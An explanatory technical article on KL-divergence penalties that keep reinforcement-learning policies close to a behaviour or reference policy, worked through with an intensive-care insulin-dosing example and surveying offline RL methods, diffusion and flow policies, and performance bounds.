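# KL regularisation toward a behaviour policy in offline and safe reinforcement learning

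## Policies, recorded data and the KL divergence

KL regularisation is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. It adds a training penalty that grows as the agent's choices differ more from those of another policy, usually the one that produced the training data or one that the designers trust. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, measures this difference. The technique is common where an agent has to learn from recorded data because trial and error would be dangerous or slow. Developers of language models also use it to keep a model close to the one they started from.

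### A controller that learns insulin doses

Clinicians in intensive care give many patients insulin through a continuous infusion and adjust the rate as blood glucose readings come in. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much can push it dangerously low. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) assembled 376,310 of these dosing decisions about 12,209 patients from the records of one US institution so that researchers could train controllers on them.

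The clinician makes each decision at a glucose reading. The state s consists of up to 400 recorded events from the past seven days, such as laboratory results, drug doses and vital signs. The action a is what the clinician then did with the infusion, which Frost and Harris classify as maintaining the rate, changing it or stopping the infusion. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

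After every action comes a reward, a number that scores the result. Frost and Harris compute it from the next glucose reading, with heavy penalties for readings that are too high or too low. The return is the sum of rewards from the present decision onward, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward ten decisions ahead counts for about 60% of its undiscounted value. Glucose readings come at irregular intervals, so Frost and Harris also trained controllers that discount by elapsed time, at 0.999 per minute, or roughly 0.94 per hour. The same records then yielded different policies, because the choice of discount is part of the controller's objective.

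The value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. For a patient whose glucose is falling, the value of "maintain" reflects both the next reading, which may look fine, and the low reading that may follow two hours later. A controller with the true Q^π could improve π by shifting probability toward actions with higher values. In practice it has only an estimate, which is least reliable for actions that are rare or absent in the records. This problem is called extrapolation error.

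A policy also shapes which states come up at all, since a controller that doses aggressively will meet more low readings. The occupancy measure describes this. For states it is

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_k γ^k P(s_k = s | π),

the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s. If a policy took every patient to a low reading at the fourth decision and at no other, that state would have an occupancy of 0.05 × 0.95³, or about 4%. Multiplying d^π(s) by π(a|s) gives the occupancy of a state and action together.

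### Learning from a fixed dataset and learning safely

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, without gathering new experience. Each record in the dataset contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give health care as a suitable setting, because hospitals can deploy a new policy only rarely and after long testing. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained an hourly insulin controller this way on data from 5,228 patients. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, learned dosing policies for type 1 diabetes from patient records and restricted the actions to a safe strategy. Outside medicine, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025),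 in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, had language models write eight solutions to each problem in a mathematics collection, then trained on those stored solutions.

The records contain what happened after the dose a clinician gave, but not what would have happened if the same patient had received a different dose at the same hour. An offline learner cannot test other doses to find out.

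Safe reinforcement learning has a different goal, and researchers use the name for two standards, one stricter than the other. Under the more common standard, each step has a cost, and the agent maximises its return while keeping the expected discounted sum of costs under a limit. For an insulin controller, the cost might be 1 when glucose falls below 70 mg/dL and 0 otherwise. This standard therefore allows some harm. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, require that training never visit unsafe states, so a single low reading would violate their standard even if the controller stayed within the limit on expected costs. They collect data with a policy that they assume stays inside a safe set of states, then penalise the learned policy for departing from that policy. They concede that in practice a small probability of unsafe visits remains.

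### The divergence in both directions

For two distributions p and q over the same actions, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) ).

Each action contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by its probability under p. The total is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

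In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) interpret KL(p‖q) using an observer who watches actions and tries to work out whether policy p or policy q is producing them. If p is producing them, KL(p‖q) is the expected amount of evidence for p over q that the observer gains.

Suppose that in some state clinicians maintain the infusion with probability 0.70, change it with probability 0.25 and stop it with probability 0.05. These probabilities define the reference policy π_ref in that state. A learned controller π chooses the same actions with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

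| Action | Reference π_ref | Learned π | Term in KL(π‖π_ref) | Term in KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.168 | 0.236 |
| Change | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.055 | −0.046 |
| Stop | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.277 | −0.069 |
| Total (nats) | | | 0.164 | 0.121 |

The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the learned policy's actions, while the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference policy's actions. The two totals differ, and most of the reverse KL comes from stopping, which the controller does four times as often as the clinicians. The forward KL comes from the controller maintaining less often than the clinicians do, and the extra stopping lowers the forward total.

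The gap between the two directions becomes extreme when one policy takes an action outside the other's support, the set of actions to which a policy gives non-zero probability. Suppose clinicians in this state maintain the infusion with probability 0.70, change it with probability 0.30 and never stop it. If the controller stops it in 1% of cases (0.69, 0.30, 0.01), the ratio for that action has zero in its denominator. The reverse KL is then infinite, by the convention stated in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026), while the forward KL is 0.010 nats.

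If the clinicians stop in 5% of cases and the controller never does (0.74, 0.26, 0), the forward KL is infinite, because the controller gives zero probability to an action the clinicians take. The reverse KL is 0.051 nats. Stopping adds nothing to it, because each action is weighted by its probability under π, and the 0.051 comes from the extra probability on the other two actions. A controller that always maintained would have a reverse KL of ln(1/0.70), or 0.36 nats. This penalty is finite, and it is small when the remaining action was already common. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, overstates this when it describes a policy under reverse KL as free to collapse onto a single mode "without penalty".

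Reverse KL is therefore usually called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) treats this as conventional wisdom that holds in certain parametrised cases. The caution is fair, because a policy flexible enough to copy the reference exactly would do so under either divergence if matching the reference were its only objective. The direction matters when the policy cannot copy the reference exactly or when the reward favours different behaviour. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) gives an example in which demonstrators steer around a tree on either side and the learner is too simple to represent both routes. Minimising forward KL spreads the learner across both routes, so it often hits the tree, whereas minimising reverse KL makes it settle on one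 side.

Infinite values are rare in working systems, because designers and fitted models tend to give every action some probability. Lim and colleagues ensure this by mixing the behaviour policy with a small share η of the uniform distribution, which keeps the KL finite. They use the mixture only in the training computation, never to collect data. With η = 0.03 and three actions, the mixture gives stopping the infusion a 1% probability even if clinicians never stop it. The reverse KL of the controller that stops in 1% of cases then falls from infinity to about two millionths of a nat.

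In its simplest form, the regularised objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the weight of the penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) writes out this objective with the KL divergence in each direction. Wu et al., Lim et al. and Hao et al. all use the reverse direction when they penalise with KL.

Summarising a whole policy in one figure also requires averaging the divergence over states. Lim and colleagues weight each state by the learned policy's occupancy, whereas Wu and colleagues, when they update the policy, average over the states in the dataset. The two averages can differ when the learned policy leads patients into conditions that the clinicians rarely saw. Divergences also add up over successive decisions. The infusion episodes in Frost and Harris's data average between 27 and 28 decisions, so a steady 0.164 nats per decision comes to about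 4.5 nats per episode.

### Three policies under similar names

Papers often run together three policies from which a learner might drift.

The behaviour policy π_b is the policy that generated the data. If a machine chose the actions, a log may contain the exact probabilities it used. Clinicians don't record the probability that they would take an action, such as stopping an infusion, so π_b is unknown for medical records.

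Researchers instead estimate the behaviour policy by fitting a model that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Wu and colleagues call this model the "cloned policy" to distinguish it from the true one. Frost and Harris trained such a clone on their insulin records and tested how well it separated the decisions in which clinicians took a given action from those in which they did not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 for stopping the infusion and 0.82 for doing nothing. These scores measure how well the clone ranks decisions, but the KL divergence depends on the probabilities themselves, so a clone can score well and still give the wrong ratio for a rare action.

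The previous iterate is the learner's own policy from an earlier round of training. Many algorithms use a trust region, a limit on how far each update can move the policy from the previous iterate. The previous iterate is easily confused with the behaviour policy because in standard versions of these algorithms it also collects the data. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) separated the two roles and found that the policy used to limit the update need not be the one that collected the data. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) uses the same separation to train language models on old samples, which may come from a policy quite different from the current model. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses a KL term toward the sampling policy for stability, and found that forward KL gave steadier learning but lower final performance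 than reverse KL. A trust region limits only the size of each update, so after many small updates an insulin controller can still end up far from anything the clinicians did.

Any of these policies can serve as the "reference policy", as can one designed for the purpose. Hao and colleagues treat the reference policy as separate from the behaviour policy and point out that when the two differ, the penalty no longer ties the learner directly to the data. Their guarantees then need the further assumption that the data cover the states and actions the best regularised policy would visit. Cohen and colleagues distinguish a trusted policy, such as that of human demonstrators, from the "base policy", a predictive model of the trusted policy that developers use as the reference.

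### Records from many hands

Wu and colleagues define the behaviour policy as the distribution of actions given the state that appears in the dataset. The definition works however many people supplied the data, but the result can be a policy that none of them follows. If half the clinicians always maintain the infusion at a certain reading and the other half always change it, the behaviour policy gives each action a probability of one half, even though no clinician chooses at random. Researchers deliberately build benchmarks with this property. *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity* (2026) pools data from two, four or ten fully deterministic policies for simulated robots.

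In each state, the mixture weights each clinician by the share of that state's records they supplied. Suppose clinicians A and B each supply half of all records, but high readings make up 5% of A's decisions and 15% of B's. B then supplies three quarters of the high readings. If A changes the rate at 90% of high readings and B at 30%, the pooled figure is 45%, compared with a plain average of 60%. A clinician's earlier treatment affects how often their patients reach a given state, and therefore the clinician's weight in that state.

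Clinicians often disagree about insulin doses. Desman and colleagues gave clinicians the full records of ten patients from their test set and compared the hourly doses they recommended with the average recommendation of two senior endocrinologists. The average difference was 0.82 units for senior intensivists, 1.15 for junior intensivists and 1.23 for nurse practitioners. Demonstrators may also vary in skill. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) models each demonstrator's data as a blend of optimal and suboptimal behaviour in unknown proportions.

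Even a single clinician can look like a mixture of policies. Frost and Harris note that bedside cues, such as how a patient looks, are not recorded. A clinician who stops the infusion whenever a patient turns pale and sweaty follows a fixed rule, but the stops look random in the data because the cue is missing. During curation, Frost and Harris also removed rate changes of more than 5.5 units an hour as outliers, so those changes lie outside the dataset's support even though the hospital's records contained them.

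### From a small divergence to acceptable behaviour

Cohen and colleagues explain the appeal of reverse KL as a safety measure: a very bad outcome that is unlikely under the reference policy should remain very unlikely under the learned one. Developers can compute the divergence before an agent treats a single patient, which makes a small value attractive as evidence. But what they want to know is whether the agent will act acceptably in the world. Which steps lead from "the measured divergence is small" to that conclusion? Anyone who draws it relies on four:

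1. A small divergence rules out important differences in action, so the controller does nearly what the reference policy would do.
2. Similar actions have similar consequences, so patients fare much as they would have under the reference policy.
3. Resemblance to recorded behaviour means realism and safety, so a controller that acts like the clinicians in the records acts plausibly and acceptably.
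4. The estimated reference policy matches the real one, so closeness to the fitted model is closeness to the clinicians themselves.

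## How the penalty works in offline learning

All four steps start from a small divergence. In offline learning, a training penalty is supposed to keep the divergence small. How well it does so depends on the penalty's weight β and on errors in the value estimate, which can pull the policy away from the data.

### Errors that fixed data cannot correct

Most offline methods learn values by bootstrapping, which means that they build each new estimate partly from older ones. For every record (s, a, r, s′), where s′ is the next state, the learner moves Q(s, a) toward the target

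r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′).

The target adds the recorded reward to the discounted value of whichever action has the highest estimated value among all those available in the next state. These include doses that no clinician gave to a patient in that condition. A neural network still estimates values for those doses by extrapolating from other cases.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) traces this extrapolation error to several causes. The data may contain nothing similar to the action, or too few records to show what usually follows it. Training also fits the actions common in the data, which may not be the ones the new policy takes.

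Any single value estimate can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum favours those that are too high. Suppose ten untried doses are all truly worth 1, and their estimates scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will then average about 2.5. A policy trained to take the highest-valued action therefore moves toward the dose whose value the network overestimates most.

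Bootstrapping then copies the error into earlier states. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, bound the process with an inequality:

ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ max_{a′} E[ζ_{k−1}(s′, a′)].

Here ζ_k is the total error after k rounds of updating, and δ_k is the error introduced in round k. At γ = 0.95, overestimating one state's value by 5 can add 4.75 to the value of the state before it and about 3 to the value of a state ten decisions earlier. A state with thousands of records can therefore have a badly wrong value if a later state has few records.

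An agent that learns online would try the overrated action, receive a poor reward and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that such optimism can even help the agent explore. An offline learner never tries the action, so its estimate stays too high.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the failure on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a standard algorithm called DDPG. In three experiments, one agent collected data and a second, offline agent trained on those data alone. One experiment used a million steps from a deliberately noisy agent, which covered a wide range of states and actions. In another, both agents learned side by side from the same growing store of data, but only the collecting agent chose the actions. The last used a million steps of expert behaviour from a fully trained agent. The offline agent did significantly worse than the collecting agent in all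 three. Given expert data, it soon drifted to actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. The side-by-side experiment isolates the cause best, because both agents had the same algorithm and data but only the collecting agent could act on its mistaken estimates and see the result.

More data of the same kind does not help. Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, on increasing amounts of expert data for a simulated running robot. At every dataset size, the returns stayed negative while the estimated values grew enormous. Expert data contains few bad actions, so adding more of it does little to correct a network that overrates a bad action.

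### The penalised objective and its solution

The KL penalty makes it costly to chase such values. In a single state, with the value estimate held fixed, the learner chooses π to maximise

Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s, a) − β KL(π(·|s)‖π_b(·|s)).

The solution follows from a short rearrangement. Define a new policy

π*(a|s) = π_b(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum of π_b(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) over all actions and makes the probabilities add to one. Writing out the logarithms turns the objective into

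β ln Z(s) − β KL(π(·|s)‖π*(·|s)).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So the best policy is π*, which is the behaviour policy with each action's probability multiplied by an exponential of that action's estimated value.

As β grows, π* approaches the behaviour policy π_b, and as β shrinks toward zero, π* puts all its probability on the highest-valued action that π_b ever takes. Actions with zero probability under π_b keep zero probability at any β, however high their estimated values.

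In the insulin controller example, suppose that clinicians in some state maintain the infusion with probability 0.90, change it with probability 0.09 and stop it with probability 0.01. The learner estimates the values of these actions at 1, 1.5 and 5, but the true value of stopping is 0.

| Action | Behaviour π_b | Estimated value | π* at β = 2 | π* at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain | 0.90 | 1 | 0.826 | 0.029 |
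| Change | 0.09 | 1.5 | 0.106 | 0.008 |
| Stop | 0.01 | 5 | 0.068 | 0.963 |

At β = 2, the controller stops the infusion in about 7% of cases, seven times as often as the clinicians. At β = 0.5, it stops the infusion in 96% of cases. The data, the estimates and the form of the penalty are the same in both columns, and only β differs.

Overestimating an action's value by ε multiplies its odds by exp(ε/β). With ε = 5, that factor is about 12 at β = 2 and about 22,000 at β = 0.5. The penalty's protection against such errors therefore depends exponentially on the size of the error relative to β, and β alone is a poor measure of it. If every reward were multiplied by ten, β would also have to be ten times as large to give the same policy, so coefficients from different papers are rarely comparable.

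The penalty's protection against an action grows slowly as the action becomes rarer in the data. Stopping the infusion becomes more likely than maintaining it once its estimated value is higher by β ln(0.90/0.01), or 4.5β. If clinicians stopped the infusion only once in a million cases, the action would be ten thousand times rarer, but the required gap would be 13.7β, so an error about three times as large would still overcome the penalty.

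A developer who measured the divergence would notice the failure at β = 0.5, where the divergence is 4.3 nats, but at β = 2 it is only 0.08 nats.

### Penalising the values or only the policy

The derivation held Q fixed, but Q itself depends on what the policy will do later. Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling this. A policy penalty applies only when the learner updates its policy, as in the objective above. A value penalty also enters the target for Q, which becomes

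r + γ ( E_{a′∼π}[Q(s′, a′)] − β KL(π(·|s′)‖π_b(·|s′)) ).

A policy penalty covers only the controller's departure from the clinicians in the current state. A value penalty also includes the departures expected in later states. It therefore lowers the estimated value of a dose that tends to bring patients into states where the controller would override the clinicians.

In the worked example, with no penalty and γ = 0.95, the overvalued state contributes 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 to the preceding state's target. At β = 2, a policy penalty reduces this contribution to 1.26 and a value penalty reduces it to 1.11. At β = 0.5, the contribution is 4.61 with the policy penalty and 2.58 with the value penalty. The value penalty removes almost half of the inflated amount at the lower β, but most of what remains is still error, because the controller's choices in the overvalued state are really worth 0.04.

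Even with a policy penalty, the value estimates can grow without limit. Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021), in *BRAC+*, prove that if the network generalises badly in a certain way, the estimated value of the current policy rises with every round, although the policy stays within the KL limit throughout. They argue that this typically happens in states with little data, where the value estimate changes steeply from one action to the next. They add a second penalty on that steepness, which becomes stronger as the policy moves away from the data. This kept the estimates from diverging, but on one of their robot datasets it also suppressed correct generalisation and lowered performance.

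Zhang and Tan (2024), in *An Implicit Trust Region Approach to Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that staying close to the behaviour policy does not ensure that each update is an improvement, so a policy can keep changing within the permitted region without getting better. Their lower bound on performance contains the product of two divergences, one from the behaviour policy and one from the previous iterate. They add a term to the reward that in effect splits the penalty between the two, with a share τ keeping each new policy close to the previous iterate and the remaining 1 − τ keeping it close to the behaviour policy.

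### Imitating the better records

The closed form also leads to a method that never asks for the value of an unrecorded action when it updates the policy. The learner fits its own policy π_θ to π* by minimising KL(π*‖π_θ). Only one part of that divergence depends on π_θ, and substituting the formula for π* turns the task into maximising

E_{a∼π_b}[ (exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)) ln π_θ(a|s) ].

The average is taken over the behaviour policy's actions, which are the recorded ones, so the learner imitates the records with a different weight on each. Subtracting the state's average value V(s) from every Q(s, a) changes nothing after normalisation, so the weight is usually written exp(A(s, a)/β), where the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better than average an action is. Implementations tend to drop the normalising factor, which depends only on the state. The result is advantage-weighted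 imitation. Such methods are attractive in practice because they need no separate model of the behaviour policy, as Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets*.

In 100 records from the worked example, 90 decisions are to maintain, 9 to change and 1 to stop. At β = 2, the one stop record counts as much as seven ordinary records. At β = 0.5, it counts as much as 2,500, and the fitted policy again stops in 96% of cases. Capping the weights at 20 would reduce that to 17%. Weighted imitation keeps the learner away from actions that nobody took, but one record with an inflated value can still outweigh the rest.

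Fitting the policy to π* minimises a forward KL divergence, although π* comes from a reverse KL penalty. A policy too simple to match π* therefore tends to spread across all the recorded alternatives, as in the example of the demonstrators who steered around a tree.

### The 2019 comparison of design choices

By 2019 researchers had proposed several penalties, each alongside other changes to the algorithm. Wu and colleagues built a common framework, behavior regularized actor critic (BRAC), that let them change one component at a time. An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic).

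The experiments used four simulated robots, with a policy trained for each until it was moderately good. Each policy generated five datasets of a million steps, one without noise and four with different kinds and amounts of random action mixed in. Every variant was trained with six learning rates and five penalty strengths. The resulting policies were run in the simulator, and the settings with the best average over the five datasets were kept.

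Wu and colleagues compared a fixed penalty weight with the adaptive one used in BEAR, Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, which adjusts the weight during training to keep the divergence below a set limit. They found that with the recommended limit, the policy almost never satisfied the constraint, so the weight kept rising. The fixed weight performed slightly but consistently better.

Wu and colleagues also compared four ways of measuring divergence: KL computed from a cloned behaviour policy, KL estimated without one, the Wasserstein distance, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and MMD compares samples from the two policies through a similarity function. None of the four was consistently better or worse. The value penalty usually did slightly better than the policy penalty, but it was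 more sensitive to the settings. Ordinary soft actor-critic, with no penalty, worked on only one of the four robots.

These results showed that some earlier conclusions had rested on poor tuning. KL looked worse than MMD when Wu and colleagues ran it with the settings that suited MMD, but the difference disappeared once each had its own settings. The results also counted against Kumar and colleagues' recommendation to restrict the policy to the behaviour policy's support without requiring it to match the probabilities. Kumar and colleagues had reasoned that if the clinicians choose almost at random, a policy that has to resemble them will be almost random too, even when the data clearly show which action is best. Wu and colleagues found no clear benefit from divergences designed for matching support. They suggest that noise in their data varied the states more than the actions within a state,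 and they expect the distinction between matching support and matching probabilities to matter in smaller problems.

The tie between the divergences may also reflect the datasets, each of which came largely from a single trained policy. Zhang and colleagues examined a behaviour policy with two separate peaks and a learned policy that can have only one. MMD was lowest when the learned policy sat between the peaks, on actions that the behaviour policy almost never took, whereas reverse KL was lower at a peak. They also disagree about fixed weights, arguing that β is hard to choose because a given value does not correspond to any particular divergence, while automatic adjustment can hold the divergence to a stated limit.

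Cai and colleagues propose varying the penalty's weight from state to state. They apply a strong penalty where the recorded actions are nearly the same, because the data there contain little information about alternatives. Where the actions vary widely, they relax the penalty and rely more on the estimated values.

### Diffusion and flow policies

Many early methods used a Gaussian policy, a bell curve centred on one action. If half the clinicians hold the infusion rate and half raise it by two units, the behaviour policy has two peaks. The solution π* can also have two peaks, since it only reweights the behaviour policy. A Gaussian can either fit one peak or spread across both, in which case it gives the highest probability to a one-unit rise that no clinician chose.

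Diffusion policies can represent action distributions with several peaks. Such a policy starts from random noise a^N and removes the noise in N small steps to produce an action a^0. The ordinary KL penalty requires the probability of that action, which is hard to compute because many different paths lead to the same action.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by penalising the whole path. They first train a diffusion model p^b on the recorded actions. The learned policy p^π starts from the same noise distribution, so the divergence between the two paths splits into a sum over the steps:

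E[ Σ_{n=1}^{N} KL( p^π(a^{n−1}|a^n, s) ‖ p^b(a^{n−1}|a^n, s) ) ].

At each step, both models use a Gaussian with the same known standard deviation σ_n. Each KL term is therefore the squared distance between the two predicted means, divided by 2σ_n², which can be computed exactly.

The pathwise divergence is at least as large as the divergence between the final actions, because two policies can take different paths to the same action. Gao and colleagues prove that the best policy under the pathwise penalty also solves the ordinary KL problem. Roughly, this policy reweights the reference model's paths according to the value of their final actions and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Gao and colleagues subtract the penalty in both the value target and the policy update. They also learn values for the partly denoised actions along the path, so that they can improve the policy one denoising step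 at a time without backpropagating through all the steps.

Flow policies work similarly but follow a learned velocity field from the noise to the action. An existing method trains a fast one-step policy and penalises the squared distance between its action and the one the flow produces from the same noise. Computing the flow's action takes several steps in every update. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning*, avoid these steps with a technique they call flow anchoring. They draw a straight line from the noise to the one-step policy's action, pick a random point on it, and penalise the difference between the line's direction and the behaviour flow's velocity at that point. This needs only one evaluation of the flow. They apply the penalty to both the policy and the value target.

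Flow anchoring has the same purpose as the KL penalty but controls the Wasserstein-2 distance instead of KL. Lee and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the learned policy and the behaviour flow is at most e^{2L} times their penalty, where L measures how sharply the velocity field can vary. This distance depends on how far apart the actions are, so it can be small even where KL is infinite. The bound loosens quickly as L grows, with the multiplier rising from about 7 at L = 1 to about 400 at L = 3.

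In benchmarks of robot movement and manipulation, the full method achieved the best score or came within 5% of it in seven of nine groups of tasks. It trained 5 to 14 times as fast as other methods that estimate the whole distribution of returns. Lee and colleagues also compared flow anchoring with two other behaviour penalties, keeping the rest of the method the same, and found that flow anchoring was best or nearly best on four of five tasks. They still tuned the weights of the penalty separately for different tasks.

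### Recent runs with and without the penalty

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, tested the KL penalty on language models that operate phones and websites by reading screenshots and issuing taps, swipes and text. They first trained each model to imitate recorded steps and used the resulting model as the reference policy. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 40,000 recorded steps. At each step the model proposed eight actions, and a program scored each one mainly by whether it matched the recorded action.

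This setup has no learned Q, so it avoids extrapolation error in value estimates. Its weakness is the reward, because matching the record is only a proxy for what the designers want. Often several taps would advance the task, but the program gives credit only for the recorded one. The model also trains on states from the records, whereas on a real phone its own mistakes take it to other screens.

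The models earned almost the same reward in training with and without the penalty. Without it, however, their performance in evaluation declined while the training reward kept rising, and their choices became much less varied. On AndroidWorld, a test in which the agent has to complete whole tasks on a phone, a weak penalty improved the smallest model's success rate, but a stronger one removed the gain. The model succeeded in 21.7% of tasks at β = 0, 25.2% at β = 0.001, 21.7% at β = 0.01 and 20.0% at β = 0.05.

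The differences are small in absolute terms. The published success rates are consistent with a test of 115 tasks, in which case the best model would have completed 29, against 25 without the penalty. The gain was the same size in a version with simpler imitation training, from 17.4% to 20.9%, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But on a test of single recorded steps from websites, the model without the penalty was slightly more accurate on its first attempt, at 43.8% against 42.7%.

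Yang and colleagues also compared scores on recorded steps with success on live tasks across many saved versions of their models. The correlation was 0.89 for versions trained with the penalty and 0.63 for those trained without it. Developers who must choose a model from its scores on recorded data therefore had a better guide when the policy had stayed near its reference. By contrast, developers training models on mathematics have recently often dropped the KL term. In that setting, a program can check the answer, and a correct solution earns full credit even if it looks nothing like a recorded one.

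### The price of staying close

Staying close to the data lowers performance when the data contain poor decisions. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the behaviour policy gives any probability to an inferior action, the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective is strictly worse than the best policy. The proof uses the closed form with β = 1. Because an exponential is never zero, every inferior action that the clinicians sometimes take keeps some probability under π*. The same reasoning holds for any β above zero. A companion theorem extends the result to weighted imitation, provided that the weights are finite.

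The paper illustrates the effect with a problem that has one state and two-dimensional actions. The best action is (0, 0), and the 10,000 recorded actions scatter around (2, 2). With three different imitation penalties, including KL, the learned policy stopped between the two points. Weighted imitation came closest to the best action. For this problem, the closed form at β = 1 gives a policy centred on (0.67, 0.67), a third of the way from the best action to the centre of the data.

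The theorem shows that there is a loss but not how large it is. In a single state with correct values, the closed form implies that the loss is at most β ln(1/π_b(a*|s)), where a* is the best action. Lowering β can therefore make the loss arbitrarily small, as long as the behaviour policy sometimes takes a*.

Lowering β is safe only if the value estimates are right. Kumar and colleagues put both considerations into one bound, for a learner that chooses from a permitted set of policies Π. The learner's eventual shortfall from the best possible value is at most

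γ/(1−γ)² × [ C(Π) × (error in the value updates) + ((1−γ)/γ) × α(Π) ].

C(Π) measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the data, and α(Π) measures how much is lost because the best policy may lie outside Π. A larger set raises C(Π) and lowers α(Π). At γ = 0.95, the formula multiplies the error term by 380 and α(Π) by 20. The bound applies to a fixed set of policies, but choosing β in a KL penalty involves the same trade-off, since a lower β lets the policy stray further.

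Proximal action replacement, the method named in the 2026 paper's title, also faces this trade-off. During training, it replaces a recorded action with the policy's own proposal when the critic's estimates suggest that the proposal leads toward higher values. Adding it to one simple algorithm raised the score on a Hopper dataset from 98.0 to 111.6, but adding it to another algorithm lowered the score on a different robot from 95.8 to 93.1. The method relies on the same value estimates that the penalty was meant to guard against. The paper therefore limits how far the replacements can go, and proves that the critic's training error has a lower bound that increases with the distance between the learned policy and the behaviour policy.

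In the worked example, the right β depends on whether the estimate of 5 for stopping the infusion is false or correct.

| β | Probability of stopping | Expected value if stopping is worth 0 | Expected value if stopping is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own policy | 1% | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 2% | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 34% | 0.70 | 2.42 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0.04 | 4.86 |

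If the estimate is correct, setting β = 2 as a precaution loses almost three quarters of the available value, which is the loss the theorem describes. If the estimate is false, the learned policy does worse than the clinicians at every β in the table, and by far the worst at the lowest β. A hundred records with one instance of stopping aren't enough to determine whether the estimate is correct.

Wu and colleagues looked for a way to choose such settings without running the policy. They found that the learned values predicted actual performance poorly, even when the values looked reasonable. In their experiments they could select β by running each policy in a simulator, but a hospital would have to choose it before the controller treated anyone.

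## What closeness guarantees about return, learning speed and safety costs

A hospital that cannot test a controller on patients would want assurance that a small divergence from its clinicians' behaviour keeps the results close to theirs. Theorists have proved such guarantees by converting the KL divergence in each state into a difference in action probabilities, then into a difference in the states the agent visits, and finally into a difference in return. Each conversion loses some precision, and the losses become severe over long tasks.

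### From nats to visited states

The total variation distance between two distributions over actions is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|.

The total variation distance between p and q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. In the first insulin example, the controller maintained the infusion with probability 0.50, against the clinicians' 0.70, and took both other actions more often than the clinicians did, so the distance is 0.20. If the two policies used a suitably shared source of random numbers, they would choose the same action 80% of the time.

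Pinsker's inequality links this distance to KL:

TV(p, q) ≤ √( KL(p‖q) / 2 ).

The example's reverse KL of 0.164 nats limits total variation to 0.29, and its forward KL of 0.121 nats limits it to 0.25, both above the true distance of 0.20. The inequality holds for both forms of KL because total variation is the same in either direction. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) relies on this to swap one direction of KL for the other in a guarantee for models that learn from automatically checkable answers. If either KL is 0.01 nats, the probability of any action can differ by at most 0.07 between the two policies.

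Small differences in action can add up to a large difference in where the agent ends up. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on this shift in terms of the occupancy measure d:

TV(d^π, d^{π_ref}) ≤ γ/(1−γ) × E_{s∼d^{π_ref}}[ TV(π(·|s), π_ref(·|s)) ].

The factor γ/(1−γ) comes from assuming the worst about every disagreement. If the controller and the clinicians choose differently at one reading, the patient may move to a state that the clinicians' choice would have avoided, and may never return to the original course. The disagreement then affects every later decision, and the discounted weights of those decisions sum to γ + γ² + … = γ/(1−γ). The factor is 19 at γ = 0.95 and 99 at γ = 0.99.

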